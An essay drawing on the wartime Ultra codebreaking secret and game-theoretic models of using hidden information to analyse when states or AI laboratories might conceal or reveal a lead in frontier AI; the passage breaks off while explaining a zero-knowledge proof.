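# Lessons from Ultra for hidden advantages in AI competition

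## Ultra and the idea of an advantage the rival cannot see

Ultra was the British codename in the Second World War for intelligence obtained by breaking the enemy's more important ciphers. Most of it came from German messages. German commanders sent many of their orders and reports by radio, which anyone with a receiver could pick up, and relied on cipher machines to make them unreadable. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England learned to read a large part of this traffic, some of it within hours. Germany kept using the machines until the end of the war, although modifying them could have shut the codebreakers out.

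Enigma was the best known of the machines. When an operator pressed a letter, current ran through a set of wired wheels and lit up a different letter. The wheels then moved, so the same letter came out differently the next time. To decipher the message, the receiver needed a machine with the same starting arrangement, called the key, which German units changed every day. Wilcox (2024), in *Solving the Enigma*, a history for the US National Security Agency, gives the theoretical number of ciphering possibilities as 3 × 10¹¹⁴ and calls the German belief in an unbreakable machine "not unjustified". Germany introduced still more complex machines to encipher teleprinter messages between Berlin and its most senior commanders. The British called this traffic Fish.

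Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. In *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, a talk at Cambridge, Hinsley (1993) said that mathematicians found the first solutions by hand, exploiting the mistakes of German operators. Reading the traffic regularly required machines. Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman developed the Bombe, which had a Polish forerunner, to recover Enigma keys quickly, and Bletchley used Colossus, the first operational electronic computer, against the Fish ciphers. Even with these machines, the codebreakers needed captured material before they could break the army and navy keys. The staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to nearly 7,000 by the beginning of 1944, according to History Today's *The Enigma of Ultra*, and the monthly output of Enigma and Fish decrypts rose to 90,000.

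Few people saw Ultra intelligence. Special liaison officers took it to commanders in the field, stayed while they read it, then took the paper back and destroyed it. A commander who wanted to act on it usually had to arrange another believable explanation for his success, such as a reconnaissance flight. Official histories left Ultra out until the 1970s.

Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, an earlier lecture under the same title, dated Ultra's real contribution only from the spring of 1941. Its clearest early success was at sea. In the four months to the end of June 1941, German U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month. Bletchley then began to read the naval Enigma with little delay, convoys steered around the waiting U-boats, and the monthly average for the rest of the year fell to 120,000 tons. On land the record was more mixed, because knowing what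 the enemy intended was of limited use to a commander without the forces to exploit it. The British had full details of the German plan for Crete in good time and still lost the island, though the attackers suffered heavy losses. At Alamein, Hinsley thought, a superiority of about five to one in tanks and aircraft counted for more than the decrypts.

Hinsley thought that Ultra shortened the war in Europe by at least two years, though he rejected the claim that it won the war. He based this estimate mainly on his view that without Ultra the Allies could not have landed in Normandy before 1946. The estimate is counterfactual, and other historians, including John Keegan, have thought that the saving might have been as small as three months. A letter in *The German Enigma Cipher Machine* also queries some details of Hinsley's Cambridge talk, which he gave without knowing that a journal would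 print it. His estimate is therefore best taken as the considered opinion of one very well-informed participant.

The events of 1942 show how easily Germany could remove the advantage. In February its navy gave the Atlantic U-boats an Enigma with a fourth wheel, and Bletchley could not read their signals again until December. For much of that time the U-boats were hunting off the American coast. When they came back to the convoy routes in the autumn, Allied losses rose steeply. They fell again once Bletchley had broken the new key, even though more U-boats were on patrol. (By March 1943 there were so many that convoys could no longer steer around them, decrypts or no decrypts.)

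Germany had not discovered Ultra when it added the wheel. In *Der Fall WICHER*, a once top-secret study that the National Security Agency declassified in 2007, Meyer counts the change among several "somewhat blind" German attempts to protect Enigma against captured or betrayed keys. A rival taking ordinary precautions can destroy a secret advantage by accident and never learn that it did so.

### Capabilities that depend on secrecy

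Secrecy helps in most military operations, but few weapons depend on it to work at all. A new tank still drives and fires after the enemy has read its specifications. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) contrasts such weapons with "clandestine capabilities", which may not work at all once the adversary knows about them. One of its examples is the alleged American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korea learned which weaknesses the technique exploited, it could repair them, and the technique would then have little or no effect.

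A clandestine capability is one that loses much or all of its effect once the rival knows how it works. A better tank also loses some of its effect once the rival learns of it, but the rival has to design, build and distribute a heavier gun or thicker armour, and the tank remains useful in the meantime. Ultra was so fragile because the countermeasure, meaning a change by the rival that removes or weakens the advantage, required much less effort than the advantage itself. Bletchley needed thousands of people and a new kind of machine, whereas Germany needed only some extra parts and better procedures. Hinsley thought that any confirmation of German suspicions would have led to "not easy but not impossible steps" to make the ciphers safe.

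Exposure might also have done worse than end the flow of information, because if Germany had known the Allies were reading Enigma, it could have kept using the system to send false orders. Britain did something very similar with German spies. Bletchley read the signals of the Abwehr, German military intelligence, so Britain could catch agents on arrival, make some of them send misleading reports home, and see from the decrypts how the Abwehr reacted.

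### Why the question arises for artificial intelligence

Present-day AI systems that write text or computer code are models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers. To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the output improves. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored as a computer file, and anyone who copies that file has the model. Compute is the processing power a developer uses to train and run a model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

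Developers do not have to release a model when they finish it. They can test it, hold it back, or use it for their own programming and research. This last practice is called internal deployment, and it allows secrecy because a company may for a time use an ability that no outsider has measured or even heard of.

*An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, notes that experts and officials regularly compare the possible arrival of artificial superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, with the birth of nuclear weapons and the short American monopoly that followed. Everybody knew of that monopoly after August 1945, so Ultra is the closer precedent for a lead that its holder does not disclose. Defense.info's *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age* compares AI competition with Bletchley because both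 contests set machines against machines. That resemblance matters less here than the fact that Germany did not know how the contest was going.

States have a military reason to want such a lead. Analysts writing for the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press 2026) argue that more powerful models and more plentiful data have made superior analysis the critical element of military advantage, both in information and in operations. Ultra gave the Allies this kind of advantage by letting commanders use their existing ships and tanks with a better picture of the enemy.

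There is also serious reason to doubt that an AI lead could stay hidden for long, because ideas in the field spread quickly. Another article from the Modern War Institute gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released R1, a model that rivalled the best American systems. DeepSeek had combined techniques from Western research while short of compute, and within months other Chinese laboratories were building on its work. The article concludes that nobody can monopolise the ideas, so competition moves to physical infrastructure and skilled people.

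If so, a secret training method would give its owner a lead of months at best. But R1 spread after DeepSeek had released it, so the case is weaker evidence about a model that never leaves the company. A rival that knows all the relevant ideas may also lack the compute to use them.

### Existence, size and means

A hidden lead is an advantage whose existence, size or means the rival does not know. A state or company can lose one of these secrets and still keep the others.

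First, a rival may not know that an advantage exists. Germany did not know about Ultra, so it kept sending orders that its enemies could read. The AI equivalent would be a laboratory that finishes a frontier model, uses it only for its own research and tells nobody. Its competitors would then plan as if the best model they knew of were the best that existed.

The size of a hidden advantage is harder to judge than its existence, even for a rival that suspects something. The designers of the German systems expected the enemy to capture machines and keys and to read some traffic in one place for a short while. According to Hinsley, they did not expect anyone to do it regularly and comprehensively. At one time Germany was using about fifty Enigma keys, and the codebreakers had to start afresh on them every midnight. Bletchley read many of these at once and had broken the highest-priority ones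 by breakfast. In AI, competitors might know that a company has an unreleased model and still not know whether it is three weeks or a year ahead of their own.

The holder of a hidden advantage can also reveal what it produces while concealing how it works. From the summer of 1941, Britain steadily sent Moscow intelligence on German plans and troop positions in the east. The Soviet government could see that Britain was well informed. To hide the source, the British attributed the material to high-ranking German officers who were passing news through Switzerland. The cover story failed because a Soviet agent at Bletchley was separately supplying decrypts. A company that sells access to a model but keeps its training data and methods secret is in much the same position. Customers and competitors can measure what the model does without learning how to build another.

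Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a response to later work by Green and Long, draws a similar distinction for weapons between a capability, which is the ability to do something, and the hardware that does it. A navy might reveal that it can hit ships accurately from several hundred miles away but keep the technical data of the missile, sensors and fire control secret. Others would then know of the lead, and perhaps roughly how large it was, without learning enough to cancel it.

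Germany did suspect that the Allies were reading Enigma, contrary to the usual short account of Ultra. German cryptanalysts had proof by late 1939 that Poland had been reading it before the war. By 1944, Meyer writes, the Germans "acted and spoke as if they knew" that the Allies were reading it too. They blamed stolen or betrayed keys. The secret of existence had therefore weakened while the secret of means held, and Germany needed to understand the means to choose the right countermeasure. Its precautions made the codebreakers' work much harder, but they guarded mainly against thieves and traitors. A laboratory whose rivals suspect that it is ahead may be similarly safe for a while if they misjudge the reason.

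Ultra raises four questions about any hidden lead in AI. How can the holder use the lead when each success gives the rival a clue? How long can an organisation of hundreds or thousands of people keep it secret? Why would a rival with able specialists and mounting losses keep trusting a system that has failed? Does an advantage that only one side can see make war between the two more or less likely?

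## Acting on a secret without giving it away

When the British used a decrypted message to sink a supply ship, the German army in North Africa lost fuel and ammunition, and the Germans and Italians had another sinking to explain. Any use of a secret brings a benefit now but may help the rival work out that the secret exists. Never using it would keep it safe but bring no benefit. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), two computer scientists who study the problem as a game, describe a trade-off between exploiting information for short-term gain and concealing it to keep a long-term advantage.

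### Waiting for high stakes

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) looked for a rule on when to risk exposing a secret by using it. He treated cracked codes, spies, double agents and new weapons as one problem, because using any of them to surprise an opponent usually risks exposing it. The stakes vary from one event to the next, so his solution is to set a threshold and use the secret only once the stakes reach it.

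He illustrated the idea with a dice game, in which a player either accepts a roll or pays to wait for a better one. Axelrod gives the average winnings for each stopping rule, and a prize of $3 per pip with a charge of $3.50 per roll reproduces all six of his figures. (The two amounts are a reconstruction by arithmetic from his results.)

| Lowest roll accepted | Average prize | Average number of rolls | Average charge | Average winnings |
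|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.50 | 1 | $3.50 | $7.00 |
| 2 | $12.00 | 1.2 | $4.20 | $7.80 |
| 3 | $13.50 | 1.5 | $5.25 | $8.25 |
| 4 | $15.00 | 2 | $7.00 | $8.00 |
| 5 | $16.50 | 3 | $10.50 | $6.00 |
| 6 | $18.00 | 6 | $21.00 | −$3.00 |

The best rule is to accept a three or better. A three pays $9, while rolling again is worth only $8.25 on average. A two pays $6, so the player should roll again. Holding out for a six loses money, because the wait costs more than the prize.

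For a codebreaker, the roll is the importance of the current battle and the charge is what is lost by waiting. That loss includes the chance that the enemy will change its cipher for its own reasons, as the German navy did in February 1942. But a codebreaker can often use a source and keep it, so the expected loss from an attack is the added risk of losing the source multiplied by the source's remaining value. Suppose a source will be worth 100 units over the rest of a war, and attacking a convoy adds five percentage points to the risk of losing it. The attack must then be worth more than five units. A believable cover that cuts the added risk to one point lowers this threshold to one unit, so the holder can use the secret more often.

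Axelrod notes that the stakes must include how relevant the secret is, since knowledge about tanks is worth little in an air battle. He also notes that the dice calculation ignores the risk that the player will run out of money while waiting for a good roll. A country close to defeat may likewise be unable to wait. Axelrod proved that a threshold is optimal in his own model, but showed that it need not be in a broader class of models built on Markov processes, in which the current situation affects which situation is likely to come next.

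Axelrod, crediting William Harris, points out that it can make sense to save a secret in war and use it in peace, contrary to what one might expect, if the risk of losing it is constant per year. Suppose a source has a 10% chance of drying up each year. In a war with an important event every month, the owner has less than a 1% chance of losing it before the next event. In a long peace with one serious crisis every five years, the chance is about 41%. The owner then has reason to use the source early on lesser things, such as influencing what the rival spends on defence, rather than risk losing it while waiting. Axelrod's *Estimating the best time to launch a cyber attack* also considers how long a secret will survive, and applies the model to software flaws.

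Because of the threshold, a rival who is saving a secret behaves predictably while little is at stake, so years of correct predictions are a poor guide to what the rival will do on the most important day. Axelrod concluded that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large.

### How much to use when the rival is watching

A holder who acts repeatedly also has to decide how closely its actions should follow what it knows, because the rival can learn from the pattern. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of this problem in the 1960s, in reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (*On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values*, 2015). *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) sets out their standard model and includes a conflict in which one side can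 understand the other's communications among its applications.

A fair coin toss before the first round sets the state to A or B, and only the holder learns which. In every round, the holder chooses Top or Bottom while the rival chooses Left or Right. Each sees the other's choice. The rival loses whatever the holder gains, but does not see the payoff.

| Holder's choice | State A, rival plays Left | State A, rival plays Right | State B, rival plays Left | State B, rival plays Right |
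|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the rival owns two ports, and only the holder knows that one of them has a weakness. Each night the holder raids one port and the rival guards one. A raid succeeds only if it hits the weak port while the rival is guarding the other.

If the holder raids the weak port from the start, it wins half a point on average on the first night. The rival then learns from the raid which port to guard, and the holder wins nothing more, so its long-run average is zero. If the holder ignores its knowledge and picks a port by coin toss each night, it averages 1/4 a night, and Renault shows that no method does better in the long run. The two approaches earn the same total over two nights, and after that the coin toss has the higher total. If the last night is known in advance, the holder could toss the coin until then and raid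 the weak port on the last night, when the rival can no longer benefit from learning the secret.

If each 1 in the table is replaced with −1, the game could describe a holder sending a convoy by one of two routes. The holder has secretly strengthened the escorts on one route, so the rival's submarines can succeed only on the other. The holder loses 1/4 a round on average if it ignores what it knows, and nothing if it always takes the safe route. Taking that route every time reveals the secret at once, but the rival cannot use it, because the route is safe even against a rival that knows. The holder therefore does best by using its secret fully from the first round.

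In some games, the holder of a secret does best by using it only partially. In one of Renault's examples, the rival has three options, and the holder earns nothing in the long run if it either follows its knowledge completely or ignores it. Its best plan is to choose once at random, picking Top with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B, and then repeat that choice forever. A rival that sees Top raises its estimate of the probability of state A from 1/2 to 3/4 and learns nothing more. One of the rival's options would lose nothing in state A, but it would lose 4 in state B, which the rival still thinks has a probability of 1/4. The holder earns 1 a round on average.

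Aumann and Maschler proved a general result that covers all these cases. Let p be the probability that the rival gives to state A, and let u(p) be the most the holder can guarantee per round while revealing nothing. For the raids on the ports, u(p) = p(1 − p); for the convoys, u(p) = −p(1 − p). The concave envelope of u, written cav u, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. On a graph it looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the curve. The long-run value of the game to the holder is

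v(p) = cav u(p) = max Σ λₛ u(pₛ), with Σ λₛ pₛ = p and Σ λₛ = 1, where no λₛ is negative.

The holder can use its actions to move the rival's belief to various new values pₛ, each with probability λₛ, and then reveal nothing more. The new beliefs must average out to the old one, because a rival that reasons correctly cannot expect in advance to change its mind in a particular direction. For the raids, the curve is an arch and the string lies along it, so moving the rival's belief gains nothing. For the convoys, the curve sags below zero between two zeros, and the string runs straight across at zero, which the holder reaches by revealing everything.

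The result assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, the state never changes, the players' interests are directly opposed, and both care about their long-run average payoff. Over a limited number of rounds, the holder can do somewhat better. In many games that would be even if nobody were informed, its total gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the gain per round shrinks towards zero. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extended part of the result to a wider class of long-run payoffs. The holder can still guarantee the concave envelope, but they give an example in which the game has no value because there is no payoff that the holder can guarantee and the rival can also hold it to.

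Models that assume a fixed state do not fit a cipher key that changes every midnight. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) studies a state that changes at random. The side with the secret may still stay silent for a while, then reveal something when the rival's belief enters an unfavourable range. Because the state keeps changing, what the rival learns goes out of date, so an occasional revelation should do less damage.

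The holder of a secret must also know what the rival believes. *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* (Sorin and Zamir, 1985) shows that if the holder is unsure what the rival believes, Aumann and Maschler's results no longer hold and the game generally has no value in the game-theoretic sense. Britain had unusual help with this because decrypts sometimes showed what the Germans suspected.

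A more basic difference from Ultra is that the rival in Aumann and Maschler's model knows the holder is informed and lacks only what the holder knows, whereas Germany did not know its enemy was informed at all. A model of Ultra would have to make the rival uncertain about whether its enemy is reading the cipher. The rival's suspicion would then be the probability it assigns to that possibility.

### Cover as arithmetic on suspicion

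Germany saw only the British moves that its aircraft, lookouts and listening posts reported. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) studies games of this kind, in which the rival receives only signals. The holder of a secret reveals nothing if each signal has the same probability whatever the secret is. A perfect cover would make these probabilities equal, and an imperfect one brings them closer together.

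Suppose a German officer thinks there is a 1% chance that the enemy is reading Enigma, or odds of 1 to 99. A convoy then slips past a line of U-boats. If convoys escape 60% of the time when the enemy is reading Enigma and 40% of the time when it is not, an escape is 1.5 times as likely when the enemy is reading it, so by Bayes' rule he should multiply his odds by 1.5. If each escape multiplies the odds by r, he reaches even odds after ln 99 / ln r escapes. That is about 11 escapes when r is 1.5, and about 48 if cover reduces r to 1.1.

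With the same percentages, the officer should multiply the odds by 2/3 for each convoy that the U-boats do find, which exactly cancels one escape. Escapes would outnumber interceptions by 11 only after about 55 convoys on average. The holder can therefore keep the secret longer by letting some opportunities go, but loses whatever those opportunities were worth.

The calculation assumes that each success is new evidence that Enigma is broken. This assumption can fail if the officer already has another explanation. If he believes the enemy has an extraordinary new radar, he expects convoys to escape whether or not Enigma is safe, so another hundred escapes will not help him choose between radar and a broken cipher.

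### What the Allies did with Ultra

In the Mediterranean, the British gave the enemy another explanation for each attack. Hinsley said that at some stages of the war they sank between 40% and 60% of the ships sailing from Europe to North Africa. Before each attack, an aircraft or submarine had to sight the ship and send a sighting signal that the enemy would intercept. Commanders had placed the scout there on purpose, but its crew did not know this. The Germans and Italians attributed their losses to British scouting and did not change their ciphers. They concluded that Britain had 400 submarines, when it had 25, and a large reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aircraft. Hinsley gave these figures from memory.

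Ultra was harder to conceal in the Atlantic, where the British used decrypts mainly to steer convoys away from U-boats. A reconnaissance aircraft could not explain why a U-boat had failed to find a convoy. U-boats saw fewer convoys even as more U-boats went to sea, and Hinsley thought this was why the Germans were most suspicious about the Atlantic. The British gave them a lasting false explanation, a miraculous Allied radar that could detect submerged boats from hundreds of miles away. They let captured U-boat men write home about the radar and told their own pilots to spread the same story if the Germans interrogated them. When a German inquiry considered whether Enigma was at fault, the cipher specialists denied it and the inquiry blamed the radar.

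American commands in Europe worked under similar rules. In *Letter from G.C. Marshall to General Eisenhower, March 15, 1944*, George Marshall (1944), the US Army chief of staff, wrote that specially trained officers were to present Ultra to commanders and advise them on using it without endangering the source. A US Army account of this work, now in the NSA's records, describes the temptation to use Ultra improperly as "well-nigh irresistible at times". Daily reminders did not entirely remove the temptation, and one officer put up a poster that reduced the regulations to five rules.

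The account also gives examples of cover arranged quickly. One morning a decrypt showed many German vehicles in woods near Marburg. The air staff ordered a reconnaissance flight over the area, the pilot reported the vehicles, and by the end of the day fighter-bomber pilots claimed hits on more than 400 of them. Another message revealed that two factories made all the medium howitzer ammunition for the German forces in the west. American bombers destroyed both within hours and hit two or more similar targets nearby to make the choice of targets look less exact.

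American officers mostly used Ultra to decide which of their other reports to believe. Prisoners, agents and photographs produced a mass of information, much of it wrong, and a decrypt could show which parts were right. Staff could then pass on the correct reports, attributed to their usual sources. They did not have to invent a cover story, because those sources were real.

The German raid on Coventry in November 1940 has become the standard example of the opposite policy, but it is poor evidence that anyone sacrificed a target to protect a source. According to the story, the British government knew the target from Ultra and left the city undefended to keep Ultra secret. Axelrod's notes record that Anthony Cave Brown accepted this, while the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn denied that Coventry was deliberately sacrificed. Hinsley went further and found "no substance" in claims that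 Ultra was of any value during the Blitz. If he was right, the government had no decrypt good enough to force such a choice. The threshold rule allows such a sacrifice when the source is valuable enough, but the practice of delaying an attack until it had a cover is better documented.

The Americans took a much larger risk with their secret when they killed Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of Japan's Combined Fleet. American codebreakers had read a Japanese message that gave the timetable of his visit to bases in the Solomon Islands. On 18 April 1943, American fighters flew hundreds of miles from Guadalcanal, met his aircraft near Bougainville and shot it down. To cover the source, the Americans circulated a story that coastwatchers, Allied observers hidden on the islands, had reported his movements.

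Such an exact meeting at such a distance is hard to put down to luck. If it were fifty times as likely when the Americans were reading the code as when they were not, it would raise a 1% suspicion that they were reading it to about a third. To kill one commander, the Americans risked a source that had helped them win at Midway the year before. They kept the source because Japan did not abandon its main naval code. That outcome does not prove the risk was sensible, because that depends on how likely exposure looked beforehand.

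The British had built up German trust in the double agents they controlled, and for the Normandy landings of June 1944 they used that trust to suggest that the main landing would come at the Pas de Calais. This fits Axelrod's rule well, because a more important occasion was unlikely to come. Ultra's part in the deception left almost no trace, because the British could follow the Abwehr's reaction in decrypts without doing anything the Germans could see. Later, on the Continent, American army groups kept maps of the Allied forces as the Germans believed them to be, and planners used these to prepare further deceptions.

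The Germans grew more anxious about Normandy in the weeks before the landing but were, in Hinsley's words, "radically uncertain as to its place and time". The decrypts are better evidence of this uncertainty than of its cause, since the Germans might have been unsure without any deception. Axelrod thought that better observation might increase the scope for deceiving an enemy. One plausible reason is that an enemy with more channels of information can be fed false information through more of them.

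### Which uses of an AI lead have natural cover

Like the Allies with Ultra, a laboratory or government with a hidden lead in AI would have to weigh the benefit of each use of its model against the risk of revealing the lead. A use gives away more when its visible results are much more likely with the lead than without it. Some uses would give away almost nothing.

Better research is probably the safest use of a hidden advantage. If a company uses an unreleased model to decide which of its own experiments to run, outsiders see at most a series of good results, which could equally come from talented staff, more compute or luck. This resembles how American officers used Ultra to sort their other reports, because the experiments are real and the company can describe them truthfully. The cover would weaken as the pace of results increased, since two years of good results at twice the normal rate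 would form a pattern like the one that troubled the Germans in the Atlantic.

Repairing one's own software is also easy to hide. Companies issue updates all the time and need not explain how they found a flaw. Like the safe convoy route, a repair keeps its value even if a rival learns of it. If others use the software, however, they can study the change and find out what was wrong. A sudden run of very difficult repairs would also attract attention.

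Financial trading offers a different kind of cover, because traders profit for many reasons and a moderate gain is unremarkable among thousands of others. The people on the other side of each trade also keep changing. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, found that an informed player can sometimes earn more against a succession of short-lived opponents than against one lasting opponent, provided that the short-lived opponents observe its past actions imperfectly. But large orders move prices, which reveals part of what the trader knows. To stay hidden, the trader would have to keep its trades small or spread them out, and so give up part of the profit.

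Other uses have little or no cover. A laboratory that publishes its model's solution to a famous open problem has to explain where the proof came from. A weapon that performs far beyond anything known would raise suspicion the first time someone used it in battle, and so would an attack on a well-defended network by a new method. Selling access lets every customer measure what the model can do. A threat based on the model requires the rival to believe in the model's abilities, so disclosure is deliberate rather than a side effect.

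Besides cover, the holder of a secret must consider how much the secret would be worth later if it stayed hidden. Britain had good reason to protect Ultra for years, since Germany showed no sign of replacing its cipher machines. A laboratory whose competitors are likely to catch up within months has much less to protect. Under Axelrod's rule, it should set a low threshold for using its lead, and it may do better to use the lead now, even if that reveals it, than to save it for an occasion that comes after competitors have caught up.

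## When to reveal a secret capability and when to conceal it

Britain had little to gain by telling Germany about Ultra. The two countries were already at war, so there was no attack left to deter, and Germany could easily have secured its ciphers. In peacetime, a state may want to reveal a secret weapon to its rival, because the weapon can't deter an attack if the rival doesn't know it exists.

Green and Long take their example from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will destroy all life on earth if America launches a nuclear attack. The Soviets have kept the machine secret, so it does not deter a rogue American general from attacking. Announcing it would not have made it less effective, since it works whether or not the Americans know about it. The choice is harder with a clandestine capability, because demonstrating it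 lets the rival design a countermeasure, and the holder may then lose both the weapon and the deterrence. The holder could instead claim the ability without proving it, but the rival may well think the claim is a bluff.

Concealment also makes a weapon harder to use well. Many players in classified American war games lack clearance for the most secret programmes, so they learn only that some unnamed capability exists and will work, which one wargamer called "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that a force that never practises with a weapon under realistic conditions will get less out of it, and may find that it does not work at all. Ultra avoided this problem because codebreakers and commanders used it every day.

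### Uniqueness and the rival's response

In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, described his department's policy: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." This does not settle which capabilities to reveal. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) examines that choice in long peacetime competition. It argues that the decision depends on whether the holder has other means of doing the same job, which it calls military uniqueness, and on how well the rival could respond. It concludes that states are more likely to signal a secret capability if it is replaceable and the rival's ability to counter it is in doubt.

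A simple calculation, not taken from Green and Long, shows how the two variables combine. Suppose there is a 10% chance of war, and revealing a capability gives the rival a 90% chance of countering it in time. If the holder would be 200 units worse off in that war without the capability, the expected loss from revealing it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 200 = 18 units. Now suppose other equipment does nearly the same job, so the holder would be only 20 units worse off, and a slower rival has only a 20% chance of countering the capability in time. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.4 units. A political gain worth five units would justify revealing the capability in the second case but not in the first.

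Green and Long's example of a capability to conceal is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to interfere electronically with Soviet military command, including the control of nuclear forces. The potential advantage in war was large, and the Soviets could apparently have repaired the weaknesses that the programme exploited fairly easily, so the United States gave them no hint of it. The account comes from East German intelligence sources. If they were right, the secret had reached the Soviet side anyway. Green and Long think the Soviets may have repaired the weaknesses in their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s.

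The United States made the opposite choice after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983. The Reagan administration released intercepted radio conversations of the Soviet air defences, which showed that Moscow was lying about how the airliner came down. This revealed that the United States could listen to these conversations, but that ability, though useful, was fairly ordinary. New procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air defence force was powerful enough to resist a major overhaul. Green and Long say this "may have been why" Washington released the conversations, but their explanation is an inference.

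The US Navy's tracking of Soviet missile submarines is better evidence that exposure can destroy an advantage. The Navy followed these submarines very successfully during the 1960s, and American leaders kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. A spy ring then told the Soviets about the tracking, they developed countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability. According to Holmes, as missile ranges grew and Western tracking improved, the Soviets also moved their submarines to waters close to home, where shore-based aircraft and missiles could protect them.

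Green and Long's last case is stealth, the design of aircraft to be hard to detect by radar. The United States let the Soviets know that the technology worked but apparently misled them about how. French intelligence had obtained a file, the Farewell Dossier, that showed what Western technology the KGB was trying to collect. American officials allegedly used it to plant false information where Soviet agents were looking. This account comes mainly from one of the people who designed the deception for the CIA, and he cites unclassified sources. In 1988 the CIA judged that Soviet knowledge of stealth had helped Moscow anticipate future threats, but it had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure* counts the unveiling of two stealth aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2, as a success against the Soviet Union. Green and Long say only that partial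 disclosure may have strengthened deterrence. The apparent lack of a countermeasure by 1988 is weak evidence that the deception worked, since stealth might have been just as hard to counter without it.

Revealing a capability can also help it spread, because other countries can learn from the disclosure that it is possible. After Hiroshima, for example, governments knew that an atomic bomb would work before they decided whether to pay for one. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised this risk of diffusion in *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long that includes their reply. Green and Long's scheme can partly account for the objection, because a rival's response can include copying a capability as well as countering it. It accounts less well for third parties, whose copies may threaten the holder long after the original rivalry has ended. The risk is greatest when doubt about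 feasibility is the main thing holding others back, and small when they already believe the idea would work and lack only the means.

### Revealing in order to provoke a response

Green and Long treat the rival's countermeasure as a drawback of disclosure. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken (2020) argues that provoking one can be the purpose, because a rival that spends money on defence against one threat cannot spend it elsewhere. To make a rival waste money, a state might show off an obsolete weapon or an abandoned line of research, or hint at a breakthrough that does not exist.

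Mahnken lists five things to consider before revealing a capability: how important the rival thinks it is, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, how quickly the rival can counter it, how much effort countering it will take, and how soon the holder can take the next step. Green and Long's two variables don't include the last consideration, which matters a great deal when technology is changing fast. A holder whose next system is nearly ready loses little when the rival learns to counter the current one.

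To provoke the right reaction, the holder needs to know in detail how the rival makes decisions. Mahnken admits that the United States understands China and Russia less well today than it understood the Soviet Union late in the Cold War. Bluffs are also risky because a rival that discovers one has reason to doubt the next disclosure, even if it is true.

*Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a 2024 report by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examines crises rather than long rivalries. Its model has an aggressor and a defender who see their rivalry as zero-sum. Neither knows the other's strength or resolve for certain. As in other bargaining models of war, a state backs down if it comes to expect that fighting would leave it worse off. In the model, revealing a secret capability is rational in three situations.

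| Purpose of revealing | What the model assumes | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| To substitute for direct military pressure | The holder is much stronger, and the rival does not realise it | The rival sees the gap and backs down without a larger show of force |
| To reduce risk | The two sides are about equal, and the rival is gambling because it fears losing ground | The rival reconsiders its chances, which gives both sides time to negotiate |
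| To compensate for weakness | Events in another war have lowered the rival's estimate of the holder | The rival raises its estimate again |

Jensen and colleagues use Russia as an example of the last purpose. They expect it to show off more new weapons than the United States because the Russian army has performed poorly in Ukraine. Their other examples are hypothetical crises over Taiwan and in the South China Sea, which illustrate the model but don't test it.

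All three situations require the rival to notice the disclosure and believe it. This is hardest when a state reveals a capability to compensate for weakness, because a state that has just done badly in battle has an obvious motive to exaggerate. Revealing a capability to reduce risk has a different problem, because the model assumes both that the rival is taking an irrational gamble and that it will respond sensibly to new information about the odds. Jensen and colleagues therefore want much better intelligence about individual leaders and their domestic politics, since a leader gambling to survive politically may go ahead anyway.

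### Proving possession without showing the means

Cryptographic tools let the holder of a secret partly avoid the choice between staying silent and demonstrating it. The simplest is a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length. Anyone who has the document can quickly compute its hash, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the hash.

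To commit to a finding, the holder writes it in a document and publishes only the document's hash. When the holder later publishes the document, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one published earlier. If the holder has changed even a comma, the hashes will not match. With the 224-bit version of SHA-3, a standard hash function, finding a document that fits a given hash would take about 2²²⁴ attempts, and finding two documents with the same hash about 2¹¹². Both are far from feasible. If the document is short or predictable, however, a rival can compute the hashes of likely guesses, so the holder should add a long random string to the document before hashing it.

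A hash proves when the holder had a document, but it proves nothing about the contents until the holder publishes the document. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the files behind their own hashes "could be empty". A dishonest holder could also publish hundreds of hashes and later reveal only the documents that make it look good. A hash is therefore a poor deterrent, but it lets the holder show later that it was telling the truth.

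A zero-knowledge proof gives the rival good evidence immediately. It convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose the holder claims to know a secret number whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. (The secret number is 10, since 10² = 100 = 77 + 23.) The two sides then repeat these steps:

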